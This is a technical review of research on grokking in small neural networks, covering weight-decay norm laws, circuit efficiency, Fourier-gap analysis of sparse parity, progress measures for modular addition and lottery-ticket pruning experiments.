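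The derivation leaves out the noise that real training adds by taking finite steps on random batches. It also assumes a balance between incoming and outgoing weights that is only approximate early on, although with the values above an initial imbalance falls to about 2% of its size within 2,000 steps. The worked example's biggest simplification is holding $g$ constant. In a real network, $g$ changes as the neuron turns and as other neurons correct the same errors. Merrill and colleagues also write their penalty as the unsquared norm of all the weights. Taken literally, this makes the decay rate vary with the total norm, but the rate is still the same for every neuron at any moment. They did not measure $g$, so the law is an untested explanation of their norm curves.

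### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, apply similar reasoning to whole circuits, the mechanisms by which a network turns inputs into answers. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits, the scores the network gives each possible answer, from a small parameter norm. Larger logits reduce the loss by making the network more confident in correct answers, while weight decay penalises the norm needed to produce them. Training therefore shifts norm towards the more efficient of two circuits, even when both already fit the training data perfectly.

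On this account, grokking needs a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which each circuit was a fixed lookup table with an adjustable strength. It grokked when all the conditions held. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, it never grew. When they let both circuits learn equally fast, test loss fell without a delay. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce grokking, but not that it does so in real networks.

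Under this account, a memorising circuit needs extra norm for nearly every new training example, whereas a circuit that computes the rule needs none. Memorisation should therefore be more efficient on small datasets, up to a critical size beyond which computing the rule becomes more efficient. Because this critical size depends only on the relative efficiency of the two circuits, it should not change with the strength of weight decay.

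Varma and colleagues tested this mainly on addition modulo 113, with a one-layer transformer. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random labels. In these networks, the norm needed for a given logit rose with the size of the dataset, but it did not in networks that had learned the rule.

They then predicted that a network which had grokked would return to memorising if they continued training it on too small a subset of the data. They call this ungrokking. Test accuracy did fall from near perfect to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Ordinary forgetting, in which new material displaces old, does not explain this well because the subset contained no new examples.

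Near the critical dataset size, both circuits might also contribute to the network's output, producing a delayed rise to middling test accuracy, called semi-grokking. The theory allows this but does not require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, and at least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training. One settled at 83% test accuracy. Other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might have done the same with more training.

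The theory does not explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn. It also relies on weight decay, although grokking can occur without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is therefore incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has a built-in bias that acts in the same direction as weight decay.

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report grokking below the critical size. They trained a teacher network on 35% of the sums modulo 113, then trained a student on sums modulo 107 to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers. With 20% of the sums modulo 107, a network without a teacher failed to generalise within 30,000 iterations, but the student succeeded, even without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising.

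This is good evidence that a falling norm is not necessary for generalisation, but it doesn't refute the idea of a critical size. The teacher's probabilities contain information about addition that the number of training examples doesn't capture. The threshold of about 25% that Singh and colleagues use may also reflect their limited training time. Varma and colleagues trained networks on only 12–16% of a similar table, and some of them generalised after far longer training.

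### How long the delay lasts

Circuit efficiency says which solution should win but not how soon. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the length of the delay from the rate of weight decay. They assume that the memorising solution has a larger norm than the generalising one, and that the gradient of the loss is close to zero once the network has memorised its data. From then on, weight decay shrinks the squared norm $V$ by a nearly constant proportion $\gamma$ per step, and the network generalises when $V$ has fallen to the level of the generalising solution:

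$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

The theorem gives the delay only up to a constant factor. Doubling either the weight decay or the learning rate should halve the delay if the two norms stay the same.

They tested the law on 293 runs, of which 258 were on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. On addition, the time to grok was close to a straight-line function of the inverse of the weight decay ($R^2 = 0.97$) and of the inverse of the learning rate ($R^2 = 0.92$). Across seven moduli, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The averages for three of the moduli show what that correlation hides:

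| Modulus | $V$ at memorisation | $V$ after grokking | Predicted delay (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,322 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,004 | 585 |

The predicted delays are in the right order, but they vary by a factor of only 1.7, while the measured delays vary by a factor of 3.6. Truong and colleagues report using the fitted contraction rate, about 0.0014 per step, but the predictions in the table match a rate of 0.002. Weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at that rate, because each step multiplies every weight by 0.999. With the fitted rate, the predictions for moduli 97 and 127 would be further from the measurements.

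The parity runs do not test the formula. The networks generalised as soon as they fitted their training data, or slightly earlier, and their squared norm then rose by 64–97%. Truong and colleagues count this as a success, because in their theory a delay requires the norm to fall. But they also assume that the norm contracts after memorisation, and here it grew. A follow-up paper, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), places sparse parity outside the regime that its contraction results cover. No one has tested whether the law predicts the delay in parity networks that do grok, like those of Merrill and colleagues.

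The follow-up makes better predictions for modular arithmetic. After calibrating two constants on one configuration, Truong and colleagues predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, over a 41-fold range. They also tried freezing the total norm or switching off weight decay at the moment of memorisation. None of the six runs altered this way grokked, while all three unmodified runs did. The weights as a whole turned about 12° from their direction at memorisation in the failed runs, compared with about 47° in the runs that grokked. The follow-up's theory therefore requires a large enough change of direction as well as a fall in norm.

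The freezing experiment might have had a different result if it had run longer. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, members of the same group held the total norm of a small network at fixed levels while it learned addition modulo 59. At the level where an unconstrained network grokked, the median time to grok was 4,077 steps. It was 1,492 steps with the norm 15% lower, 13,426 with the norm 15% higher, and about 28,000 with the norm 30% higher. A higher norm delayed grokking roughly exponentially but did not prevent it, although stopping at 20,000 steps would have made it look as if the 30% higher norm did. The delay law therefore describes how quickly an unconstrained network reaches a norm at which it generalises fast, without showing that generalisation requires that norm.

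The results also depend on architecture. Many transformers, including BERT, use layer normalisation, which rescales activations and so cancels much of the effect of weight size. When *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* repeated the experiment on an attention model with layer normalisation, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect on the timing of generalisation.

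### A falling total and a few growing neurons

Merrill and colleagues emphasise the growth of a few neurons, while the delay law depends on the total norm shrinking, but both can happen in the same network. Suppose that 1,000 neurons all start with norm 1, so the total norm is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. If eight of them grow to norm 5 and the other 992 shrink to 0.1, the squared norms add up to $8 \times 25 + 992 \times 0.01 \approx 210$, and the total norm falls to about 14. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, the total norm also falls as the generalising circuit grows, because that circuit produces the same outputs with a smaller norm.

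The total can also rise. If the eight neurons in this example each reached norm 12, their squared norms alone would add up to 1,152, more than the starting total. A network that never builds a large memorising solution has little norm to lose, which may be why the norm rose in the parity runs of Truong and colleagues. A rising total norm is therefore evidence against the delay law in that network, but is compatible with the growth law for single neurons.

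### Rival explanations

An alternative account explains grokking by a change in the network's features. A network whose weights barely move from their random starting values behaves almost like a linear model, adjusting how much it relies on features it already has. According to Singh and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues studied polynomial regression and linked grokking to a late shift from this "lazy" regime to a "rich" one, in which the features themselves change. In the growth law, learning features means that neurons change direction. Both accounts require useful directions and large enough norms, but they differ on which is missing during the plateau.

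In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) describe what the learned features might look like. They call a classifier normal-aligned if its output at each training example changes only along the direction of that example, as in a detector that compares a signal with a stored copy. They prove that, when no structure links the training examples, such a classifier minimises the loss under a limit on how steeply the output may vary. In a one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, a weaker form of this alignment rose along with test accuracy. They report that GrokAlign, a training penalty that encourages normal alignment, substantially speeds up grokking.

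However, normal alignment can't explain generalisation in the parity task. A network that has learned the rule ignores 37 of the 40 inputs, so its output varies only along the other three. The cosine of the angle between any direction within those three inputs and a full string of 40 values is at most $\sqrt{3/40}$, or about 0.27, where perfect alignment would be 1. "Sparse" in the title of Walker and colleagues' paper refers to the training data, not the number of active neurons.

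Another proposed explanation is rounding error. Networks with many possible answers usually convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum. After memorising its data, a network can keep lowering the loss by making all its logits larger. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct answer's logit exceeds each of 112 others by a little over 20, its probability rounds to exactly 1, and the learning signal from that answer disappears. Weight decay would then help by keeping the logits small. Singh and colleagues adopt this explanation from Prieto and colleagues and also use their replacement for softmax, StableMax, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. They report that StableMax cut the time to grok from around 10,000 iterations to about 6,000.

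Merrill and colleagues' parity networks use no softmax, so softmax rounding cannot have delayed their generalisation. Their hinge loss causes a similar standstill because it is designed to give no gradient once all the margins reach 1. In both cases, weight decay restores the gradient by shrinking the outputs.

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* challenges the focus on squared weights by showing that a small penalty on another property can also induce grokking if a solution with that property generalises. Examples include penalties on the sum of absolute weights, which favour sparse solutions, and on the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favour low-rank matrices. In many of the cases without weight decay, the network generalised even though the Euclidean norm grew, which weakens the case for using that norm as a general indicator of grokking.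 In a network with one hidden layer, however, squared weight decay also favours sparsity, because it acts as a penalty on the sum of the neurons' contributions.

### Observations that separate the accounts

The most direct way to distinguish the accounts is to train without weight decay. With $\lambda = 0$, the growth law still lets useful neurons grow, but neurons with $g = 0$ keep their size, so a network could generalise without most of its neurons shrinking. The delay law predicts no grokking in this case, because nothing reduces the norm. The run that Power and colleagues found to grok without weight decay and the student networks that Singh and colleagues trained are both evidence against the delay law as a general law.

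Ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised stops doing so after further training on less data, supports the circuit efficiency explanation. A late shift to feature learning and rounding errors give no obvious reason why a network should lose features it has already learned. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before they observed it, including that it would not depend on the strength of weight decay. A similar experiment for parity would continue training a network with six active neurons on a much smaller set of strings, to see whether a dense subnetwork takes over again.

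Changing the loss function or the numerical precision tests the rounding explanation separately from the others. If rounding causes a delay, switching to 64-bit arithmetic with everything else unchanged should shorten it. None of the norm-based explanations predicts this.

Telling late feature learning from slow decay would require measuring the neurons' directions separately from their norms. The share of a neuron's squared norm that falls on the three relevant inputs shows how closely it points towards them. If this share rises in the future subnetwork only shortly before the subnetwork's norm does, late feature learning caused the delay in generalisation. If the share is high long before the jump, and test accuracy improves only as the rest of the layer shrinks, the cause was slow decay.

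## Progress that the loss does not show before the jump

A long plateau in test accuracy could mean that the network finds the hidden positions suddenly, by something close to luck, or that it approaches them gradually in a way that accuracy does not reflect. Barak and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations, mostly in networks that receive new random strings at every step.

### Evidence against a lucky find

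Fifteen of the tested configurations learned parity reliably. They included networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons whose activation function rises and falls like a wave, and a network that multiplies several weighted sums together. A transformer and two networks barely wide enough to represent the answer also learned it, but only with batches of at least 16 strings.

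The standard for success was lenient. A configuration passed if at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one of four learning rates. But the fifteen passed with every batch size tried, from 1 to 1,024 strings, and with three loss functions and three kinds of random starting weights.

The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, where the small constant $\alpha$ depended on the architecture. Nothing in the networks favoured rules with few relevant inputs, so a blind search would have had to try every subset of the positions, and 30 positions have more than a billion subsets. For larger $n$, the training time grew faster than this power law, so the formula applies only to small $n$.

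A search limited to sets of size $k$ would also take about $n^k$ steps, so the scaling alone can't rule out luck. The spread of training times is more informative. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$ there are 19,600 possible sets. If each step tried one at random, about 50 searches in a million would succeed on the first try, and no later step would be more likely to be the one that succeeded. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none succeeded near the start, though some took far longer than usual.

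They also trained repeatedly from the same starting weights with different random batches. These runs succeeded at similar times, whereas changing the starting weights changed the timing a great deal. If training were a random search driven by the batches, changing the batches should have affected the timing more.

A random search would also be faster in a wider network, which has more neurons that could succeed by chance. For $k = 3$ and $n$ of 30, 40 and 50, Barak and colleagues varied the width from one neuron to three million, with 1,000 runs per setting. In very wide networks the training time levelled off, and extra neurons mainly helped by preventing unusually slow runs.

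The networks don't seem to be imitating Gaussian elimination either, since that method needs correct labels. A ReLU network with 100 neurons still learned a puzzle with 50 positions after experimenters randomly flipped 49% of its training labels.

### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues explain the steady progress by showing that, from the first step, the gradient can distinguish the hidden positions from the others. Although no weighted sum of the inputs correlates with the label, a ReLU neuron is active on some strings and inactive on others, and this pattern carries information.

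In a puzzle with $n = 5$ whose hidden positions are the first two, $y = x_1 x_2$. A single ReLU neuron has all five weights at 1 and no constant. The loss is $-y$ times the neuron's output, which Barak and colleagues call the correlation loss. The neuron is active on the 16 of the 32 strings that contain at least three +1s. On those strings, the derivative of the loss with respect to weight $i$ is $-y x_i$, and on the others it is zero. The gradient for weight $i$ is the mean of these derivatives over all 32 strings.

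For the first weight, $y x_1$ simplifies to $x_2$, because $x_1$ appears twice and $x_1^2 = 1$. Among the 16 active strings, $x_2$ is +1 in 11 and −1 in 5, because the neuron activates on strings with mostly +1s. The gradient is $-(11-5)/32 = -0.1875$, and by symmetry the second weight has the same gradient.

For the third weight, $y x_3$ is the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, which is +1 in 7 active strings and −1 in 9. The gradient is $-(7-9)/32 = +0.0625$, the same as for the fourth and fifth weights. One descent step with a learning rate of 1 raises the two relevant weights to 1.1875 and lowers the other three to 0.9375. The larger weights now identify the two inputs that determine the parity, although a single ReLU neuron can't compute it.

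In general, the gradient on a relevant weight depends on how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with the product of the other $k-1$ hidden values, while the gradient on an irrelevant weight depends on its correlation with a product of $k+1$ values. These correlations are called Fourier coefficients because functions of strings can be built from products of ±1 values, as sounds can be built from sine waves. A neuron has a Fourier gap of $\gamma$ at the hidden set if every coefficient for a product of $k-1$ values is larger in absolute value than every coefficient for a product of $k+1$ values by at least $\gamma$. In the example, the gap is $0.1875 - 0.0625 = 0.125$.

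With equal weights, the neuron's activity is a majority vote over the inputs, and the Fourier coefficients of majority votes have exact formulas. The gap shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, which is why the task gets harder. For $n = 41$, the formulas give a relevant gradient of about 0.063 in size when $k = 2$, but only about 0.0016 when $k = 4$. A batch of $B$ random strings estimates the gradient with a typical error of about $0.7/\sqrt{B}$. This error is as large as the signal with about 130 strings when $k = 2$ and about 190,000 when $k = 4$. Identifying the hidden set takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ strings, ignoring logarithmic factors.

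The gap disappears for odd $k$ if the neuron has no constant, because the majority vote then has no correlation with products of an even number of inputs. Merrill and colleagues use $k = 3$, but every neuron in their networks has a constant, which breaks the symmetry that removes this correlation.

### A proof for ReLU networks

Barak and colleagues used the Fourier gap to prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can learn sparse parity, but the proof relies on a training procedure that hardly anyone would use in practice. It requires an even $k$, an odd and fairly large $n$, and starting weights of exactly +1 or −1. Half of the neurons start as copies of the other half with the signs of their outgoing weights reversed, so the untrained network outputs zero on every string. Each batch must contain on the order of $n^k$ strings.

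The first step sets the weight decay to its maximum, which erases the starting weights and leaves only the gradient. The procedure then freezes the hidden layer and trains only the outgoing weights. All the feature learning therefore happens in one very large step, and the proof does not cover a plateau.

The theorem shows that the first gradient contains enough information to solve the puzzle, but not whether ordinary training gathers the same information over thousands of small batches. Barak and colleagues have numerical evidence that it could. They computed exact gaps for neurons with random weights and $n = 15$, and a sizeable fraction were comparable to the gap of the majority vote. In a single neuron with a sine-wave activation, the gap grew during training, and their theory does not explain this growth.

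### How steady growth produces a jump

To analyse a whole training run, Barak and colleagues used a simpler network. It divides the inputs into $k$ equal blocks, each containing one hidden position, takes a weighted sum within each block, and multiplies the sums. Under the correlation loss, with the gradient averaged over all strings, only the weights on the hidden positions change. Each of these weights grows at a rate equal to the product of the others.

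Suppose that $k = 3$ and every weight starts at 1. The three relevant weights then stay equal, and their common value $v$ obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The weight grows at an increasing rate throughout and becomes infinite at $t = 1$. It doubles by $t = 0.5$, again by $t = 0.75$, and again by $t = 0.875$.

Now let each block contain 10,000 inputs. The 9,999 irrelevant weights stay at 1 and together add random noise with a typical size of 100 to the block's sum. A relevant weight of 10 is small compared with this noise. The table uses the Gaussian approximation to the noise, and its third column gives the correlation between the sign of one block's sum and that block's hidden value.

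| Time $t$ | Relevant weight $v$ | Correlation in one block | Error of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.499998 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.080 | 0.4997 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

At $t = 0.9$ the relevant weights are ten times their starting size, but the network's accuracy is still practically at chance. This is partly because the weights grow mostly at the end, and partly because the network's answer depends on the signs of all three sums. Its correlation with the label is therefore the cube of the correlation in one block, and the cube of 0.08 is about 0.0005. Early progress will be hard to see for the same reason in any task that requires several components to work at once.

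The plateau theorem makes this general. For $k \geq 3$ and blocks of $n'$ inputs, the share of training time that the network spends with an error above 49% is at least

$$1 - O\left((n')^{1-k/2}\right)$$

Longer inputs therefore make the jump look more abrupt. In the example, the error reaches 49% at about $t = 0.97$. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and holds when the product of the initial relevant weights is positive, which happens half the time with random signs. A separate theorem covers ordinary training with batches of any size and a learning rate that adapts to the weights. It guarantees success within roughly $(n')^{2k-1}$ steps.

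Strictly speaking, the theorem describes a plateau in the error rather than the loss. The average correlation loss in this network is $-v^3$, which falls from −1 to −1,000 by $t = 0.9$. This fall would be invisible on a batch of ordinary size, because the network's output on a single string is typically about a million in magnitude.

A plateau isn't inevitable, even for parity. Barak and colleagues found that 1,000-neuron networks with a power function as the activation reduced their error steadily from the start when trained on large batches. ReLU networks still plateaued at every batch size.

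### Measuring progress during the plateau

A progress measure is a quantity computed from the network's internals that changes steadily while loss and accuracy stay flat. For parity, Barak and colleagues used the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, $\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert_\infty$.

Barak and colleagues treat each weight as taking a random walk, because every batch gives a noisy gradient. The noise adds up in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, but a consistent push adds up in proportion to the number of steps. If the push is 0.01 per step and the noise is 1, after 100 steps the push adds up to 1 and the noise to 10. They are equal after 10,000 steps, and after a million the push adds up to 10,000 and the noise to only 1,000. A Fourier gap gives the relevant weights a consistent push, so the largest weight change eventually exceeds what chance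 could produce. In their experiments, the researchers could distinguish this growth from random drift while the loss and accuracy still showed no progress.

Measuring how far individual weights move can reveal changes that barely affect a neuron's norm. For example, if a neuron has 40 incoming weights of 0.1 and the three relevant ones double, its norm rises by only 11%. This may be one reason Merrill and colleagues saw only a slight rise before the jump in the norms of the neurons that later formed the subnetwork.

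However, the random-walk argument depends on fresh data. If a network trains on the same 1,000 strings repeatedly, the chance correlations in those strings push its weights in the same direction on every pass, as consistently as the real rule does. Large weight movement could then mean that the network is memorising.

*Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, the 2024 study of the neural tangent kernel, looks at this harder case. The kernel's main patterns, the ones the network can learn fastest at a given point in training, do not start to depend on the relevant inputs until delayed generalisation begins.

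This supports the explanation that the features change late, rather than existing all along and taking effect only once the rest of the network fades. But if the patterns change only as generalisation begins, they give little or no warning of it. The study's interpretation of the patterns also relies on comparing them with the hidden positions, which the experimenter knows only because the puzzle is artificial.

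Barak and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the features to change during training. They show that no fixed set of features can solve all the parity puzzles of a given size unless the number of features, or the weights on them, is very large. This result gives little reason to expect a change in the network of Merrill and colleagues, which has 42,000 parameters, while its puzzle has only 9,880 possible hidden sets. Evidence that this network's features change has to come from measurement.

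### Restricted and excluded loss in modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a trained network does modular addition, then looked for the same method at earlier checkpoints. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113, with strong weight decay. It fitted the training sums quickly but took about 10,000 epochs to generalise.

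The network turns addition into rotation. It represents the number $a$ as an angle, $2\pi k a/113$, where the whole number $k$ is a frequency. Trigonometric identities then give the sine and cosine of the angle for $a+b$. The score for a candidate answer $c$ is a weighted sum, over a few frequencies, of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

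The main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because eight steps of that size almost complete a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

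Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. This is stronger evidence than a match between weights and a formula, because it shows that the network's answers depend on these components. They converted the test into two progress measures:

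- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the network learns to add by rotation.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are missing. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers, since memorisation should be spread over all frequencies.

Until epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising without the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, a period Nanda and colleagues call circuit formation, training and test loss stayed flat while excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Test loss dropped suddenly only during cleanup, their name for the last period, from epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

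"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" concludes that the circuit forms well before the network groks. The rise in excluded loss is good evidence that the network relied on the circuit before the jump. But restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit was probably still getting stronger when test loss dropped. The jump may therefore not be due only to the removal of memorised answers.

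### How starting weights decide which frequency wins

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigate where the frequencies come from. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on the complete table of sums modulo 23. Each neuron began with a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies and ended with one.

For their theory they replaced ReLU with squaring. A neuron's incoming weights then form a wave with a size $\alpha$ and a phase $\phi$ (how far the wave is shifted) for each frequency, and its outgoing weights form another with size $\beta$ and phase $\psi$. When the neuron squares the sum of the waves for $a$ and $b$, the result contains a wave for $a+b$ with phase $2\phi$. The outgoing wave matches it if $\psi = 2\phi$. The mismatch $D = 2\phi - \psi$ controls how fast both waves grow, with $p$ standing for the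 modulus:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

The phases rotate towards each other, so $D$ shrinks towards zero. From then on the waves grow much like the weights in the product network, at a rate proportional to the square of their size. Such growth turns a small lead into a large one: if $dv/dt = v^2$, two values that start at 1 and 0.9 reach 100 and about 8 by $t = 0.99$. He et al. prove that, when all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch becomes the largest. In experiments with unequal sizes, starting with a larger wave also helped a frequency become the largest.

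They call this a lottery, with the random starting weights as the tickets. It is consistent with the earlier finding that starting weights largely set the timing in parity networks. The proof applies only to squared activations, very small starting weights and the complete dataset, and only to the early stage before the neurons affect one another. It explains which frequency wins within each neuron, but not why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied kept only five frequencies overall.

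The competition here also differs from the one in parity networks because frequencies compete inside each neuron, and all 512 neurons end up with waves of nearly the same size. The finished network is sparse in frequencies but not in neurons, so the pruning procedure of Merrill and colleagues, which looks for a few neurons with large norms, would probably miss its structure.

He and colleagues then trained on 75% of the table with weight decay, and the network grokked. By the end of memorisation it solved the training sums and the same sums with the two numbers swapped, but no others. Test loss then fell sharply as weight decay removed the losing frequencies from each neuron, while the total norm was still rising. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the total norm was already falling before test loss dropped. So even on the same kind of task, the direction of the total norm does not reliably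 indicate how close a network is to generalising.

### Predicting a jump without knowing the solution

Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires a list of the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues obtained from the finished network. A new run with different starting weights may settle on other frequencies, so the old list may not help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually build progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general threshold for predicting when a jump will happen. Measuring weight movement in parity networks does not require knowing the hidden set, but Barak and colleagues did not use it to predict the jump either.

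Several papers from 2026 look for signals that can be computed during training without understanding the solution. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, which measured the curvature of the loss in directions perpendicular to the training path. This curvature rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600–1,600 steps before the network generalised. Artificially increasing the curvature did not make the network generalise sooner, so curvature may be a useful warning sign without causing generalisation.

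*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tries to predict the number of steps remaining. It uses spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate a spectrum and high when many contribute equally. The fitted formula is

$$\Delta T = C_1\,(\tilde H - \tilde H^*)^{1.65}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the time left, $\tilde H$ is the current entropy and $\tilde H^*$ is a threshold. The formula explains about half of the variation in the time left ($R^2 = 0.543$), across 1,428 measurements from 10 training runs.

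The paper reports an average advance warning of about 12,000 steps, roughly half of the training budget. The warning is counted from the moment the prediction first comes within 20% of the true time. Nobody can identify that moment until the jump has happened, which limits the figure's use as a warning. The fit also uses only runs that grokked, so it does not show how often the formula would predict a jump that never comes.

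*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) criticises an earlier set of spectral warning signs for lacking a stated lead time, a false-alarm rate and a comparison with simpler predictors. It reports forecasts for individual training runs, made in advance and with a margin of error, drawing on companion papers that link the timing of grokking to the total weight norm. But its own label-free indicator failed a confirmation test. A spectral measure that tracks past jumps well may therefore fail on new ones.

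A network can learn the right feature without reaching high accuracy. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones. Even when the weight on the useful feature is close to its ideal value, leftover contributions from the irrelevant features can delay or prevent high test accuracy. The product network has the same problem. A relevant weight of 100 gives an error of 34% when the noise has a typical size of 100, but would give almost no error if the noise were ten times smaller. To predict the jump, a measure would have to track the noise as well as the growing feature.

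## Whether sparsity causes generalisation or follows it

In the parity networks of Merrill and colleagues, the active subnetwork shrank while test accuracy jumped. At least three causal accounts fit that timing.

If sparsity causes generalisation, sparsification should start before test accuracy rises, a network that is sparse from the start should generalise sooner, and a network that stays dense should not generalise.

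If sparsity follows generalisation, the network first learns the rule, and most of its neurons are then no longer needed. Sparsification should therefore start no earlier than the rise in accuracy. Forcing sparsity from the start of training should not help and may do harm, because the network may need the extra neurons while it is still learning the rule.

On a common-cause explanation, weight decay produces both sparsity and generalisation by eroding the memorised solution. Stronger weight decay should then make both happen earlier, and switching it off should prevent both. Making the network sparse by other means should not change when it generalises.

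Different accounts may hold for different tasks. A test also has to distinguish how many parts a network keeps from which parts it keeps. Two neurons with three connections each are equally sparse, but in the parity task only a neuron connected to the three hidden positions can detect one of the patterns in those positions.

### Tickets from networks that have grokked

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposes that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can learn the task on its own about as well as the full network. To find a ticket, Frankle and Carbin train the full network, delete its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and train again. In VGG-19, an image-recognition network, they found winning tickets after deleting up to 98.5% of the weights. Tickets with new random starting weights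 learned more slowly and reached lower test accuracy.

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested whether sparse subnetworks, or "tickets", shorten the delay before generalisation. Their main network adds two numbers modulo 67. It maps each number to a list of 500 values, adds the two lists and passes the result through 48 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 40% of 2,211 sums, with a weight decay of 1.0. Once it had generalised, they made a mask that removed the 60% of weights with the smallest absolute values. They then reset the rest to their starting values and retrained them with the mask fixed. They call the resulting subnetwork a grokked ticket.

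The ticket's test accuracy rose at nearly the same time as the dense network's training accuracy, so little of the delay remained. Minegishi and colleagues also divided the time to reach 95% test accuracy by the time to reach 95% training accuracy. This ratio was lowest with 70% of the weights deleted. It somewhat overstates the benefit of heavy pruning, because heavily pruned tickets also took longer to memorise. For example, a network that generalises at step 2,000 has a ratio of 10 if it memorises at step 200, but only 5 if it memorises at step 400. With 90% of the weights deleted, the ticket did not generalise.

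Tickets also shortened the delay in a one-layer transformer, and on other modular arithmetic operations, polynomial regression, sparse parity and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Minegishi and colleagues took masks from the addition network every 2,000 epochs. Only masks from after epoch 25,000 produced tickets that generalised perfectly, and a ticket's accuracy corresponded to the dense network's accuracy at the epoch the mask came from. The largest weights therefore did not form a good subnetwork until the dense network had generalised.

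The masks also changed fastest between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was rising fastest. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that structural change drives generalisation, but the two changes happened at the same time, so we can't tell from their timing which one drove the other.

### Controls for norm and sparsity

A ticket starts with a smaller weight norm than the dense network, which could shorten the delay by itself. To test this, Minegishi and colleagues multiplied a dense network's starting weights by a constant so that its norm matched the ticket's. If the mask keeps 40% of the weights and those weights are of typical size, the constant is about $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. They also made a version that matched the ticket's sum of absolute weights. The ticket generalised much faster than both, with three sets of starting weights, so a smaller total norm at the start doesn't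 explain its advantage. The advantage could still come from how the ticket's norm is divided between layers, which a single constant can't reproduce.

To test whether sparsity explained the grokked ticket's advantage, the researchers deleted the same share of weights either at random or with one of three methods that choose connections before training (GraSP, SNIP and SynFlow). All three methods did worse than the dense network, and in some cases worse than random deletion. The grokked ticket's advantage therefore came from which connections it kept rather than how few it kept.

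### What a mask can reveal about the solution

A mask from a solved network can contain much of the answer. Suppose a network has learned the parity of three hidden positions among 40 inputs, and its largest incoming weights are all on those three. A mask that keeps only those weights removes the other 37 inputs from the next network, which no longer has to do the hard part of the task, finding the three positions. It only has to learn the labels of eight patterns, and each pattern appears about 125 times in 1,000 training strings.

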